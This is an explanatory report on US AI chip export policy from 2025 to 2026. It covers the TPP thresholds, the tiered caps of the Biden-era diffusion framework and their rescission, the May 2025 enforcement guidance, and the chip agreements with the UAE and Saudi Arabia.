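# US AI export and infrastructure policy since 2025: from diffusion controls to export promotion

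## How the United States controls AI chips and what it can ask in return

The United States government decides which foreign buyers may receive the most powerful chips for artificial intelligence (AI). It also owns land where companies want to build data centers and issues some of the permits they need. In January 2025, the outgoing Biden administration issued a rule that would have rationed AI chips worldwide and made larger volumes conditional on meeting security standards. The Trump administration dropped that plan in May 2025 and began to promote American AI abroad through chip agreements in the Gulf, an AI Action Plan and government-backed export packages. In November 2026 it formally rescinded the Biden rule and added new license requirements.

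Under most of these measures, the US government gives permission, land or support, and a company or foreign government accepts terms in return. Some terms guard against theft or misuse of the technology, while others bring in investment or revenue. Much of the dispute over the new policy is about whether it kept the protective terms, or whether the government now gives permission, land and support only to serve industrial policy.

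Since an executive order in late September 2026, federal agencies have used "Super Intelligence" or "SI" instead of "AI". The order keeps the existing statutory definition of AI. Some agencies still mix the two terms, as Giella reported in *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

### Why chips matter, and why US rules reach Taiwan

Training and running an AI model both consist mainly of multiplying very large tables of numbers. Graphics processing units (GPUs), first built for games and other graphics, do thousands of these multiplications at once. Del Sozzo, Fleming and colleagues call GPUs the de facto standard for both tasks in *How Much Progress Has There Been in NVIDIA Datacenter GPUs?* (2026). They found that the 16-bit computing speed of data center GPUs from Nvidia, the dominant supplier, has doubled about every 1.43 years. The computing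 demand of large models doubles every 6 to 10 months. Faster chips alone cannot meet that demand, so developers also buy more chips.

A developer restricted to Nvidia's older H200 chip could build a training cluster as powerful as one made of the newest chips at roughly 50% higher cost, according to *Should the US Sell Hopper Chips to China?* (2025). This is why officials worry about total volumes as well as the best single chip. The analysis is by the Institute for Progress (IFP), a Washington think tank that argues for strict controls. IFP estimated that, with no exports and no smuggling, the United States would have 21 to 49 times as much AI computing power from 2026 production as China, depending on which number format is used to measure it.

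Nvidia designs these chips in California, but the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, so a chip shipped from Taiwan to Abu Dhabi may never enter the United States. US law still applies to it through the foreign direct product rules, which are enforced by the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department's export control agency. Under BIS's *§ 734.9 Foreign-Direct Product (FDP) Rules*, a foreign-made chip can fall under American regulations if it is the direct product of certain US technology or software. It can also fall under them if the plant that made it, or any essential piece of equipment in that plant, including testing machines, is a direct product of such technology or software. Advanced chip factories depend on American tools and design software, so in practice the rules cover nearly every leading AI chip.

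The rule for advanced computing chips also has a destination test, which is met when the exporter knows that a chip is going to a country in one of the listed groups, or to a company anywhere in the world whose headquarters or ultimate parent is in Macau or Country Group D:5. D:5 is the list of countries under a US arms embargo, and it includes China, so a Chinese company cannot avoid the rule by taking delivery in Malaysia. Whether a shipment covered by the regulations needs a license depends on the type of chip, where it is going, who will use it and for what.

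### Total processing performance

To decide which chips need a license, BIS needs a number. It uses total processing performance (TPP), with a formula from the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Implementation of Additional Export Controls* (2023), the chip rule of October 2023:

TPP = 2 × MacTOPS × bit length of the operation

MacTOPS is the chip's theoretical peak rate of multiply-accumulate steps (multiplying two numbers and adding a third), in trillions per second. The formula multiplies this by 2 because the industry counts each step as two operations. Manufacturers' datasheets already include that doubling, so the score is the advertised trillions of operations per second multiplied by the number of bits. If a chip scores differently in different number formats, the highest score counts.

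The H100, a 2022 Nvidia chip commonly used as a yardstick, shows how the calculation works and where it can go wrong. Nvidia advertises 1,979 trillion 16-bit operations per second, but that figure assumes sparsity, a shortcut for tables in which at least half the entries are zero. The rate without sparsity is half that, according to a footnote in an early datasheet from Nvidia (2024). BIS counts only the rate without sparsity, so the calculation is about 989 × 16, or roughly 15,800. The result is the same at 8 bits, because the chip does twice as many operations on numbers half as long.

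The 2023 rule put chips with a TPP of at least 4,800 in the most strictly controlled class. It also included chips with a TPP of at least 1,600 if their "performance density" (TPP divided by chip area in square millimeters) was at least 5.92. Without this second test, a supplier could have provided the same computing power by selling a larger number of small chips. An H100's TPP is about 3.3 times the 4,800 threshold. IFP's statement that the H100 exceeds the threshold almost tenfold fits only the 1,600 figure.

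One weakness of TPP is that it leaves out memory. Processing speed usually limits training, but as IFP notes, running a finished model is more often limited by how fast data moves in and out of memory. The H200 has the same processor and TPP as the H100, but it runs models better because it has more and faster memory. TPP is easy to add up across chips. A provision still shown in August 2026 on CustomsMobile, a website that mirrors federal regulations, has applicants state the combined TPP of all the chips in each item they want to export. For 1,000 H100s, that would be about 15.8 million.

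### The controls of 2022 and 2023

BIS first restricted advanced AI chips on October 7, 2022, with a rule aimed at China and, in its own account, at weapons programs and high-tech surveillance. A year later it replaced the technical criteria with TPP and performance density, and extended the license requirement to Country Groups D:1, D:4 and D:5, leaving out close partners that appear on two other lists. Saudi Arabia, the United Arab Emirates and Qatar are all in D:4, a list drawn up over missile technology, so the requirement covered the Gulf well before 2025. It was a fairly gentle one on paper. The Bureau of Industry and Security set a presumption of approval for destinations outside Macau and D:5, unless the buyer or its ultimate parent had its headquarters there, and a presumption of denial for Macau and D:5 themselves. A notice in the Federal Register (2025) confirmed in February of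 that year that the requirement for the three groups remained in effect. The January 2025 framework went further, with a worldwide license requirement, three tiers of countries and caps on volume, and it also placed the Bureau of Industry and Security's first controls on the weights of certain advanced closed models. (Weights are the learned numbers that make up a trained model; whoever copies them has the model.)

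### How a license works

An export license is permission to ship a particular item to a particular buyer. According to the National Law Review, the application identifies the exporter and the end user, including who owns the end user and what it does. It also lists the chips' specifications, quantities, value and intended use, which is often supported by a signed certificate from the buyer.

Under *Part 750*, the procedural rules of the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) as of March 2026, BIS has nine days to approve a license application, give notice that it intends to deny it, return it, or refer it to other departments, chiefly Defense, State and Energy. Those departments have 30 days to recommend approval, approval with conditions, or denial, and BIS treats silence as no objection. If they disagree, the case moves up through three interagency bodies and can end with the President.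 The whole process has a 90-day limit.

That time limit can be paused while an applicant considers conditions that BIS has proposed, while officials verify the buyer's identity, and while the US government seeks assurances from a foreign government about how the chips will be used. When BIS intends to refuse an application, it must tell the applicant which changes, if any, would make it reconsider. Conditions can therefore result from negotiation with the company and sometimes with another government.

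The standard wording on every license from the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), reproduced in its *Standard License Condition FAQs*, limits the license to the items, end uses and parties described in the application. Specific conditions narrow it further, and the exporter must tell the other parties about them. A false statement in the application voids the license from its first day, and BIS may revoke any license without notice. Revocation cannot bring back chips that have already shipped, so if a buyer wants more chips every year, refusing the next license is probably the stronger threat.

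License conditions are hard to judge from outside because BIS must by law keep most licensing information confidential unless it finds that release is in the national interest. The public seldom sees the actual terms of a license and has to rely on rules, announcements and leaks. Other departments can lack this information too. *Better Information Sharing Would Strengthen Export Controls, Report Says*, a summary of findings by the Government Accountability Office, Congress's audit agency, includes a recommendation that BIS consult the reviewing agencies before it changes license conditions.

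### Land, permits and the strength of the government's hand

Data centers in the United States need no export license, but they need a site and a lot of electricity. The federal government owns more than a quarter of the country's land and can lease some of it to developers. It also issues permits, for example for filling wetlands or running power lines across public land, and conducts environmental reviews that can delay a project for years. A lease is a contract, so the government has wide freedom to set its terms, including on security or model testing. Permits give it much less freedom. An official deciding on a wetlands permit can ask for changes that protect wetlands, but has no obvious basis for asking what an AI model can do.

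*Why U.S. Technology Controls Keep Faltering, and How to Save Them* (Bloomfield and Gordon, 2026) argues that the US government's leverage over technology companies has weakened greatly since the Cold War. In 1960 the federal government paid for 65% of American research and development, and companies that depended on its contracts had little reason to fight its export rules. By 2024 its share was 19%. Federal purchases now make up less than 1% of sales at firms such as Microsoft and Micron, while Chinese orders made up more than 20% of Nvidia's sales in 2022. Strict controls now cost these companies revenue, so they lobby against the controls, and policy swings back and forth. Bloomfield and Gordon propose compensating firms with tax credits so that the controls can stay in place.

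They consider the objection that a refused license costs Nvidia little while factories are already selling every chip they can make, because the chips can be sold in another country. They reply that companies plan research around the size of their future market, which seems right for the long run. But during a shortage, the government can insist on conditions with less fear of hurting its own industry, because other customers are waiting for the same chips.

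### Four kinds of condition

The terms that the government can attach to chips or land differ in what they are meant to achieve:

- A security condition requires protection of chips, data centers or model weights against theft and intrusion. Example: the operator must encrypt model weights and limit which employees can reach them.
- A diversion condition concerns who may receive or use the chips. Diversion in the narrow sense is the movement of chips from an approved buyer to a forbidden one. Example: the buyer must check who owns each of its customers and report twice a year where the chips are.
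- A safety condition concerns the AI models themselves. Example: a developer must test a new model for its ability to help make biological weapons before releasing it.
- A commercial condition asks for investment, payment, purchases of American goods or a share of revenue. Example: a foreign buyer must invest a dollar in US data centers for every dollar it spends on its own.

Guards, encryption and vetted staff would not stop a Gulf company with a license for 10,000 H100s from renting the chips over the network to a developer in Shenzhen, even if its security met the highest standard. Bloomfield and Gordon write that leading Chinese AI companies have gained access to billions of dollars' worth of advanced Nvidia chips through the cloud. BIS addressed this practice in its November 2026 rule on remote access.

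Even if the company also screens every customer and can account for every chip, a hacker could steal a customer's model weights without changing the chip count. Even with good security and honest customers, an approved developer could train and publish a model that gives amateurs real help with a pathogen. Only a safety condition addresses that risk, but a safety test doesn't protect a model that passes it from theft.

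Money does not replace any of these protections. An investment pledge does not restrict who can access the chips or what they train. A share of revenue may even work against the protections, because a government that earns money from each sale has a reason to approve more sales.

The categories overlap somewhat. A customer check meant to prevent diversion will also keep out some spies who pose as customers, and a locked building protects the chips as well as the weights. But officials need different evidence for each. They can verify an investment from company accounts, and an inspector can count chips in a hall. Someone has to try to break into the network to find out whether the weights are safe, and someone needs access to a model to find out what it can do. A license to ship chips does not by itself provide that access.

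## The AI Diffusion Framework and its rescission

Before 2025, BIS had mainly decided which countries were too risky to receive advanced chips. In its *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025), it also tried to decide how many chips most other countries could have. BIS published the framework on January 15, five days before President Biden left office. The framework required a license to send advanced chips anywhere in the world, but allowed exceptions and quotas that depended on the country, the size of the order and the security measures the buyer accepted. Companies had until May 15 to comply, and until January 2026 to meet the most demanding security standards.

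### Three tiers of countries

Lawyers soon called the rule's three groups of countries "tiers". The top tier was the United States and 18 partners: Australia, Belgium, Canada, Denmark, Finland, France, Germany, Ireland, Italy, Japan, the Netherlands, New Zealand, Norway, South Korea, Spain, Sweden, Taiwan and the United Kingdom. BIS chose partners whose governments had taken steps against diversion and whose companies were likely to use AI in ways that served American and allied security.

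A company located and headquartered in this tier could receive chips without a license after signing a certificate. The certificate required it to promise not to pass the chips to companies from outside the tier or rent those companies enough computing power to train the most advanced models. An Emirati company with a data center in Germany could not use this exception because its headquarters were outside the tier.

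The bottom tier was Macau and Country Group D:5, where BIS left its existing near-ban unchanged. In *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework*, the law firm Perkins Coie counted 22 countries in that group, including China, Russia and Iran.

Every other country was in the middle tier, including India, Israel, Singapore, Switzerland, the Gulf states, and NATO members such as Poland and Portugal. Only ten of the European Union's 27 members were in the top tier.

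For each middle-tier country, BIS set a cap of 790 million TPP on the chips that ordinary license holders could install from 2025 through 2027. An H100 scores about 15,800 TPP, so the cap equaled about 50,000 H100s. BIS would presume approval of license applications until a country reached its cap, then refuse further ones. The cap measured computing power, so a chip with twice the TPP counted twice as much toward it. Chips that broke or left the country no longer counted.

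India and Malta had the same cap. A government could get its cap doubled by giving the United States assurances about how it would protect the chips.

A separate exception for small orders let any one buyer receive up to 26.9 million TPP a year, about 1,700 H100s, without a license. The chips had to come directly from the exporter, because a chain of distributors makes it harder to see who ends up with them. The buyer also had to certify that it had not reached the limit through other suppliers, and the exporter had to notify BIS of any shipment above 3.2 million TPP. BIS planned to count licensed chips toward a country's cap, so these small orders apparently would not have counted.

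| Limit in the middle tier | TPP | Approximate H100s |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Shipment size above which exporters had to notify BIS | 3.2 million | 200 |
| Small-order exception, per buyer per year | 26.9 million | 1,700 |
| Country cap, 2025–2027 | 790 million | 50,000 |
| Country cap with government assurances | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
| National validated end user, per company per country, end of 2025 | 1.58 billion | 100,000 |
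| The same, end of 2026 | 4.27 billion | 270,000 |
| The same, 2027 | 5.06 billion | 320,000 |

### Validated end users

The last three rows of the table cover companies that could far exceed the country cap. A "validated end user" is a company that the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) has vetted in advance, so that suppliers can ship to it without a new license for each order. The program originally covered buyers in India and China. In a rule filed in September 2024, BIS opened it to data centers in countries to which advanced chip exports already required a license, except countries in Country Group D:5.

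To join, a data center operator had to list its current and potential customers and describe its network, security plans and dealings with blacklisted organizations. Its national government had to give the Commerce and State Departments assurances about safe use of the technology. The operator also had to accept on-site reviews by American officials. If a committee of agencies approved the application, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) would send a letter with case-specific conditions, such as barring staff who worked for certain countries or limiting how much computing power the operator could provide to them. BIS set no general quota.

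In January 2025 BIS kept this approach, wrote out a standard set of conditions, and split the program in two.

A *universal* validated end user had to have its headquarters in the top tier. With one authorization it could build data centers anywhere outside Macau and D:5, within limits on where it put its computing power:

- no more than 25% outside the top tier
- no more than 7% in any single country outside the top tier
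- for American companies, no more than 50% outside the United States

An American cloud company that owned chips equal to a million H100s would have to keep at least 500,000 of them in the United States. It could put up to 250,000 in middle-tier countries, with no more than 70,000 (7%) in any one country. Those 70,000 alone would exceed the country cap for ordinary license holders.

A company from a middle-tier country could become a *national* validated end user if its government had reached an arrangement with the United States. Each company had a separate quota for each country, which rose from about 40,000 H100s in early 2025 to about 320,000 in 2027. BIS set these amounts roughly 12 months, or one generation, behind the cluster size it expected developers to need for the most advanced models.

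BIS's *Public Information for Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* explained that chips bought by either kind of validated company did not count against the country cap. Two national validated end users could therefore have installed the equivalent of 640,000 H100s in a single middle-tier country by 2027, and American cloud companies could have added more. The cap of 50,000 applied only to buyers that BIS had not vetted, so it understates what such a country could have received. It also gave those buyers a strong reason to apply for vetting.

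### What validated companies had to do

BIS set out the terms in 19 numbered paragraphs. Data centers had to meet FedRAMP High, the US government's security standard for cloud services that hold its most sensitive unclassified data, and an accredited outside assessor had to confirm this every year. Server rooms could not have windows. Each site needed either round-the-clock guard patrols or an intrusion detection system with a 15-minute response time. Operators also needed ways to detect tampering and a plan to prevent anyone from seizing the chips.

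Other requirements protected the weights of the most advanced models. Operators had to store them on devices that no other organization used. They also had to limit how fast information could leave through any interface connected to the weights, because an intruder who reaches a server still has to copy a very large file out of it. If the permitted rate would let someone extract the weights within six months, BIS allowed access only through a narrow, well-secured interface, such as one that answers users' questions. For a one-terabyte model, that rate is about 63 kilobytes per second.

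Companies had to vet everyone with access to the data center. They could not give unescorted access to people who had worked for the government, military or intelligence services of a D:5 country, and they had to look more closely at anyone who had worked for a company based in one. A validated company also had to be free of ties to foreign military and intelligence users of concern, and had to report all but very small Chinese ownership stakes.

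The supply-chain rules required the company to show that it no longer depended on advanced chips or networking equipment from Chinese companies, which in practice excluded Huawei. It also had to track American chips in transit, inspect them on arrival and report any theft, loss or tampering within 30 days. At the end of the chips' working life, it had to dispose of them in a way that BIS could verify.

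Every February and August, validated companies had to give BIS a count of the chips at each facility, including those lost, broken or resold. They had to keep records for five years and give auditors access to those records and to their buildings. If a company broke the terms, BIS could revoke its status in one country or worldwide.

The remaining terms limited how validated companies could use the chips. Without permission, a validated company could not train a model above the rule's threshold in a middle-tier country, or rent out computing power for such training to a company from outside the top tier. It could run finished models for customers anywhere the rule allowed. It also had to make sure nobody used the chips for repression or unlawful surveillance.

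Almost all of these conditions for getting more chips concerned security or diversion, though the ban on Chinese equipment also helped American suppliers. BIS did not require developers to test models for dangerous abilities, and it did not ask for investment in the United States or a share of revenue.

### The control on model weights

BIS also placed a worldwide license requirement on the weights of closed models (those with unpublished weights) trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. It used training computation as a stand-in for a model's ability because more computation generally produces a more capable model, and developers usually fix the amount in advance. BIS acknowledged that better measures might appear later.

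If an H100 achieves 40% of its 989 trillion 16-bit operations per second in practice, reaching the model-weight threshold of 10²⁶ operations takes roughly 2.9 million chip-days. A buyer with 1,700 H100s, acquired under the small-order exception, would need almost five years. A middle-tier country that put its whole cap of 50,000 H100s into one cluster would need about two months. The country cap therefore allowed such a country to reach the threshold but kept it behind the leading developers, which BIS expected to build much larger clusters.

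BIS would presume denial of licenses to send controlled weights outside the top tier. The main exception allowed companies headquartered in the top tier to store weights anywhere except Macau and D:5 countries, if the facility met the security and personnel standards. An American developer could therefore run its best model from a secure data center in Dubai, but would normally not get permission to transfer the weights to an Emirati company.

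BIS also extended the control to models trained abroad, through a new foreign direct product rule that brought weights produced on controlled American chips under US regulations. It warned American cloud providers about customers that were US subsidiaries of companies from outside the top tier. If such a customer trained a controlled model in the United States, its parent could easily download the weights abroad, so the provider was supposed to ask before the training began.

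Published weights were exempt. BIS knew of no open model trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and judged that the benefits of open models to researchers and small companies outweighed the risks for the moment. Developers could further train an open model without bringing it under the control if the additional training used no more than 2 × 10²⁵ operations or 25% of the original training operations, whichever was higher.

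A second part of the exemption could have weakened the control over time. BIS did not require a license for a closed model less capable than the best open one, since there would be little reason to steal weights when better ones were free to download. That was sensible, but if a Chinese company published an open model stronger than some American closed models above the threshold, those closed models would no longer need a license.

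Users could still reach any model over the internet, and BIS argued that this could give people abroad most of the economic benefit of advanced AI while the weights stayed in secure places. It also hoped that slower diffusion would give developers time to understand the risks of each generation of models and find ways to reduce them. This was the closest the framework came to a safety policy, and it depended on developers choosing to use the time for that work.

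### Arguments over the rule

BIS first justified the framework as a response to diversion, citing public reports that Chinese companies had bought controlled chips through subsidiaries in countries without license requirements. It argued that requiring licenses for every country would let officials see where large numbers of chips were going and attach conditions before the chips shipped.

The caps also gave the US government bargaining power over buyers. A company in Malaysia that has reached its quota has a very good reason to pay for guards, audits and staff vetting, but it would have little reason to do so if it could buy any number of chips. BIS said the allocations should encourage companies to qualify as validated end users. It also wanted the largest training clusters to stay in places with a low risk of theft, regardless of whether any particular buyer was honest.

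The most common objection was commercial. In *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule*, the law firm Wiley reported that allies and American AI companies thought the rule could weaken competitiveness and undermine innovation. Ken Glueck, an executive vice president at Oracle, argued in January 2025 that it would shrink the global chip market for American firms by 80% and hand that market to China.

Glueck's figure is hard to reconcile with the rule's text. Top-tier countries kept nearly free access, small orders were exempt, and Oracle itself could have applied for universal status. Chinese factories also had few chips to spare. IFP estimated that 2026 production would give the United States at least 21 times as much AI computing power as China, which suggests that a buyer who hit the cap would have struggled to buy as many Chinese chips instead. The argument is stronger over a longer period, because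 if middle-tier governments expected American quotas to be permanent, they would have reason to support other suppliers and Chinese chipmakers would have reason to expand.

The geographic limits also constrained companies that wanted one very large site abroad. A cloud company with the equivalent of 200,000 H100s could put only 7% of them, or 14,000, in a single middle-tier country, however well it protected them. BIS could argue that concentration is itself a risk, since a local government might seize the chips or a change of alliances might expose them. But a percentage cap let larger companies put more chips in each country, and a company's size has little to do with how secure it is.

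Nvidia complained that the rule would control technology already found in ordinary gaming computers. BIS had largely dealt with this by extending an existing exception for chips not designed or marketed for data centers to every country outside Macau and Country Group D:5, but not to companies based in those places. Nvidia's broader complaint, that officials would be managing a worldwide market through quotas, is harder to answer. BIS had to predict in January 2025 how many chips each country should have through 2027, in an industry where a chip generation lasts about a year.

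BIS expected the rule to produce only about 800 additional submissions. That estimate seems low for a system with worldwide licensing, buyer certificates and shipment notices, and it does not include the work of negotiating assurances with dozens of governments.

Allied governments objected to the ranking of countries. The European Commission said it was concerned about restrictions on some member states, and that Europe was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk. Because goods move freely within the EU's single market, treating Germany and Poland differently was difficult to defend as trade policy. It made more sense as a measure against diversion, since member states still handle most export enforcement themselves.

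The ranking of countries was probably the weakest part of the design. The 2024 data center program already offered access in return for security measures, without a fixed quota for each country. But it applied only where a license was already required, so an operator in Poland had no reason to join because it could buy the chips without one. BIS needed some worldwide restriction to make the security conditions matter everywhere, but it is less clear that it needed the same cap for countries as different as India and Malta.

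### May 2025: the announcement and three guidance documents

On May 13, 2025, two days before companies had to comply, the Trump administration said it would rescind the rule. BIS said in *Department of Commerce Announces Rescission of Biden-Era Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Rule* (2025) that the requirements would have stifled American innovation, burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them "second-tier status". Jeffery Kessler, the head of BIS, told enforcement officials not to apply the rule. He promised to share American AI with trusted countries while keeping it from adversaries.

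The announcement did not address the argument about theft from data centers or the security of model weights, or say whether BIS would keep the standards for validated companies in some other form. On the same day, however, BIS published three documents about diversion and Chinese AI. *AI Diffusion Rule Out but BIS Increases Compliance Obligations for Companies*, by the law firm Morrison Foerster, describes the result as a trade in which companies do more checking in exchange for easier business with the former middle tier.

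BIS's *Guidance on Application of General Prohibition 10 (GP10)* (2025) applies an existing rule to advanced Chinese chips, such as Huawei's. The rule forbids people to buy, use, store, finance or service an item when they know that someone has broken US export rules in connection with it. BIS reasons that Chinese designers probably use American software, and that the factories making their chips probably use equipment based on American technology. Sending the design to the factory and the finished chip back to the designer therefore probably required US licenses. If nobody obtained them, anyone who uses the chip knowing this also violates US export rules.

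BIS named three Huawei chips, the Ascend 910B, 910C and 910D, and said it would presume the prohibition applied to them. The same reasoning covered any comparable chip from a company based in Macau or a country in Country Group D:5. Penalties could include prison, fines and loss of export privileges. A buyer was supposed to ask its supplier for proof that the necessary licenses existed. BIS made an exception for people who obtained a chip only to test what it could do.

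BIS's first press release said that using Ascend chips anywhere in the world violated American export controls. The later version refers only to "risks". The law firm Akin noted the revision on May 16 in *BIS Rescinds AI Diffusion Rule and Issues New Guidance* (2025).

Lawyers described the guidance differently. Crowell & Moring's *U.S. Department of Commerce Rescinds Biden Administration’s AI Diffusion Export Control Rule* told clients that it effectively bans both Americans and foreigners from using or servicing these chips. A&O Shearman's *AI Diffusion Rule Rescinded* stressed that the three documents are not official rules. Both descriptions are fair. The guidance created no new prohibition, but the existing one depends on what a company knows, and a company that has read the guidance can hardly claim ignorance.

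The second document, a policy statement, covers remote access to chips, which the older rules had largely left unregulated. BIS (2025) said that access to advanced chips for training AI models could support weapons of mass destruction or military intelligence in D:5 countries, which include China. Exporters and cloud providers might therefore need a license under existing "catch-all" rules, which apply to dangerous uses even when the item would not otherwise need a license.

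The warning covered training "for or on behalf of" companies based in China or other embargoed countries, according to the law firm Hughes Hubbard's *BIS Lays Groundwork for More High Probability Based Enforcement*. The firm also pointed out that BIS could put foreign companies on the Entity List, its trade blacklist, even if they had not violated any rule. BIS said that activities such as training models that could support those military uses could be grounds for listing. For a data center operator in Malaysia that depends on Nvidia, the risk of losing its supplier may matter more than a fine.

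The policy statement still left a large gap, because a developer in Shenzhen that rents chips to train a shopping assistant has no obvious connection with weapons or intelligence, even if someone later adapts the model for the military. The January rule had been simpler for validated companies. It barred them from renting computing power to customers from outside the top tier to train any model above the threshold, whatever the model's purpose.

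BIS's *Industry Guidance to Prevent Diversion of Advanced Computing Integrated Circuits* (2025) mostly advised exporters on warning signs that a buyer might be a front for someone else and on steps to take before a sale. One step, which Wiley's alert also describes, is to check whether a data center of more than 10 megawatts has the infrastructure to run the chips. A buyer who orders thousands of chips without the electricity to use them may be planning to send them elsewhere.

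Exporters had no new duty to follow each step, but the warning signs could still have legal consequences. In an alert republished as Mondaq's *US Export Controls on AI Diffusion Officially Paused*, the law firm WilmerHale argued that all three documents give exporters "knowledge" that can trigger a license requirement. An exporter who ignores a listed warning sign will find it harder to deny suspicion later. The law firm Gibson Dunn said in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Chip Guidance Signals Aggressive Enforcement on the Way Law Firms Say* (2025) that cloud companies were a particular target, both as buyers of chips and as sellers of computing time.

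BIS had thus replaced advance approval with enforcement after the fact. Under the January rule, officials would have known before a sale how many chips a large buyer wanted and how it planned to protect them. Under the May guidance, sellers in most of the former middle tier decided for themselves whether a deal looked suspicious, and BIS would learn of a mistake only if it investigated. BIS kept the diversion conditions in this weaker form but dropped the security conditions, since none of the three documents set standards for guards, staff vetting or the storage of model weights.

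The law firm Akin thought the administration might also be using the Huawei guidance to seek leverage over other countries in talks about chips, Export Compliance Daily reported. If Huawei's chips carry a legal risk, a government that wants advanced computing has to turn to the United States and may accept American security terms. This would serve some of the same purpose as the country caps, but through private negotiation instead of published conditions.

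### The promised replacement and the old text

In May 2025, BIS promised a regulation to formalize the rescission and, later, a replacement rule. The law firm Baker McKenzie noted in *BIS Begins Rescinding AI Diffusion Rule* that BIS gave no date or details.

The drafts that reached the press had different aims. In July 2025 Bloomberg reported on a narrow one that would restrict AI chip shipments to Malaysia and Thailand, which officials suspected were routes for smuggling to China. In March 2026 Reuters described a much broader proposal, in which officials considered making exports of 200,000 chips or more depend on foreign investment in American AI data centers or on security guarantees.

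Like the Biden framework, the 2026 proposal required more of larger buyers, but it added a commercial condition that the framework lacked. If investment could replace security guarantees, a rich country could have paid for access without protecting the chips any better. If officials had required both investment and guarantees, the proposal would have been stricter than the old rule for the largest buyers.

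CustomsMobile's *Supplement No. 10 to Part 748* shows that the old rule's 19 paragraphs of conditions were still in the regulations in August 2026. The license application instructions on CustomsMobile also still called for a separate form for each country with a TPP allocation, although BIS had said 15 months earlier that it would not enforce the allocation system. Official records also left the next step unclear. BIS (2025) had requested comments on a docket titled "Redesigned Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion", which received 67, while the government's regulatory agenda listed the same rule under "Rescinding".

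The lack of a formal repeal probably made little practical difference to most exporters, since BIS had promised not to enforce the rule. But the promise gave them less protection than a repeal, because BIS could have reversed it without writing a new rule. A company that shipped H100s to Poland without a license after May 15, 2025 was relying on a press release. Companies planning data centers over several years also had to guess whether the replacement would bring back quotas, require investment or do neither.

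Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates still needed licenses under the 2023 rule, so the administration could refuse them chips or set terms. It began negotiating large agreements with both the same week it dropped the framework.

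## The chip agreements with the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia

On the day BIS stopped enforcing the framework, President Trump arrived in Riyadh to begin a four-day tour of the Gulf. In Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates (UAE), he announced agreements on AI alongside deals for aircraft, energy and metals. The Commerce Department used its power over export licenses cautiously at first. By July 2026, it had given up most of that power for exports to the UAE, but not for exports to Saudi Arabia.

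### The Abu Dhabi campus and the launch of Humain

The UAE agreement centers on a planned campus in Abu Dhabi with 5 gigawatts of data center capacity. The Commerce Department's *UAE and US Presidents attend the unveiling of Phase 1* (2025) describes a 10-square-mile site that will run on nuclear, solar and gas power. Nearly half the world's population lives within 3,200 km of the UAE, close enough for AI services to respond quickly.

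G42, the UAE's national AI company, is building the campus. Its chairman, Sheikh Tahnoon bin Zayed Al Nahyan, is the country's national security adviser and the brother of its president. The first gigawatt is Stargate UAE, a cluster that G42 is building for OpenAI with Oracle, Cisco, Nvidia and the Japanese investor SoftBank.

The official announcements did not say how many chips the UAE could buy. Reuters reported a preliminary agreement for 500,000 of Nvidia's most advanced chips a year, starting in 2025, according to Algemeiner's *Trump Announces $200 Billion in Deals During UAE Visit, AI Agreement Signed*. Reuters also reported that 100,000 of them a year would go to G42 and the rest to American companies with data centers in the UAE. Mohammed Soliman of the Middle East Institute, a Washington think tank, estimates that a gigawatt of capacity needs about 500,000 chips. At that rate, the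 reported allowance would fill the campus in five years.

In return, the UAE promised to invest in, build or finance American data centers "at least as large and as powerful as those in the UAE", according to the White House's *President Donald J. Trump Secures $200 Billion in New U.S.-UAE Deals* (2025). The promise was part of a ten-year, $1.4 trillion investment pledge from March 2025. The UAE also promised to bring its national security regulations closer to American ones and to prevent the diversion of American technology.

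The matching pledge is a fairly loose commercial condition. The White House did not say how large a stake has to be, so an Emirati fund could buy a small stake in a Texas data center that was going ahead anyway and count its full capacity. It also set no deadlines, so the Abu Dhabi data centers could open years before the American ones.

Saudi Arabia launched Humain, a national AI company owned by the kingdom's Public Investment Fund, the day before Trump arrived. Nvidia said that week that it would supply Humain with several hundred thousand chips over five years, starting with 18,000 GB300s, its newest chips at the time. AMD, Nvidia's main American rival, announced a separate plan with Humain for 500 megawatts of capacity.

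By November 2025 the Saudi plans had grown. Humain said it would buy 600,000 Nvidia chips, and Elon Musk announced a 500-megawatt data center with Humain for his AI company xAI (Hancock, *Gulf’s $AI Ambitions at Risk*, 2026). In return, Saudi Arabia promised to invest $600 billion in the United States, which the White House presented as the main result of the visit (*President Donald J. Trump Secures Historic $600 Billion Investment Commitment*, 2025).

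### Microsoft's licenses

Microsoft disclosed in November 2025 that licenses from the Biden administration had let it accumulate the equivalent of 21,500 A100s in the UAE, using a mix of A100s, H100s and H200s. (The A100 is Nvidia's data center chip from 2020.) Microsoft was one of the few companies to obtain such licenses, and it gave much of the credit to its work on the cybersecurity and national security conditions attached to them.

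In September 2025, four months after the Abu Dhabi announcement, Microsoft became the first company to get UAE licenses from the Trump administration. The licenses covered GB300s equivalent to another 60,400 A100s. The disclosure was awkward for the White House because Trump had said that Nvidia's best chips would not leave the United States, as the Associated Press's *Microsoft to send Nvidia’s top AI chips to the UAE* (2025) pointed out in its headline.

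The licensed chips had not shipped by early November. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, expected delivery within months and said they would go into the company's own data centers in the UAE, according to Middle East Online's *Microsoft announces $15.2 billion AI investments in UAE*. Oracle also received approval for projects in the UAE. Varma notes in *G42 gets US approval for advanced AI chip exports* that these early licenses did not cover Emirati companies.

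Officials had good reasons to start with American companies. Microsoft has far more to lose by angering the US government than the UAE's, and BIS can question its executives or fine it without another government's help. Microsoft uses the chips to offer models from OpenAI, Anthropic and others, so people in the UAE can use American AI without an Emirati company owning the hardware.

### The November 2025 approvals

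On November 19, 2025, during a visit by Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman to Washington, the Commerce Department approved chip sales directly to G42 and Humain. Its *Statement on UAE and Saudi Chip Exports* allowed the companies to buy "the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia Blackwell chips (GB300s)". The wording could mean 35,000 in total, but Bloomberg's *US Approval for Advanced Chips Boosts UAE, Saudi AI Ambitions* (2025) reported that each company would get that many. Because the limit is expressed as an equivalent number of Nvidia chips, the companies could also fill it with chips from AMD or other suppliers.

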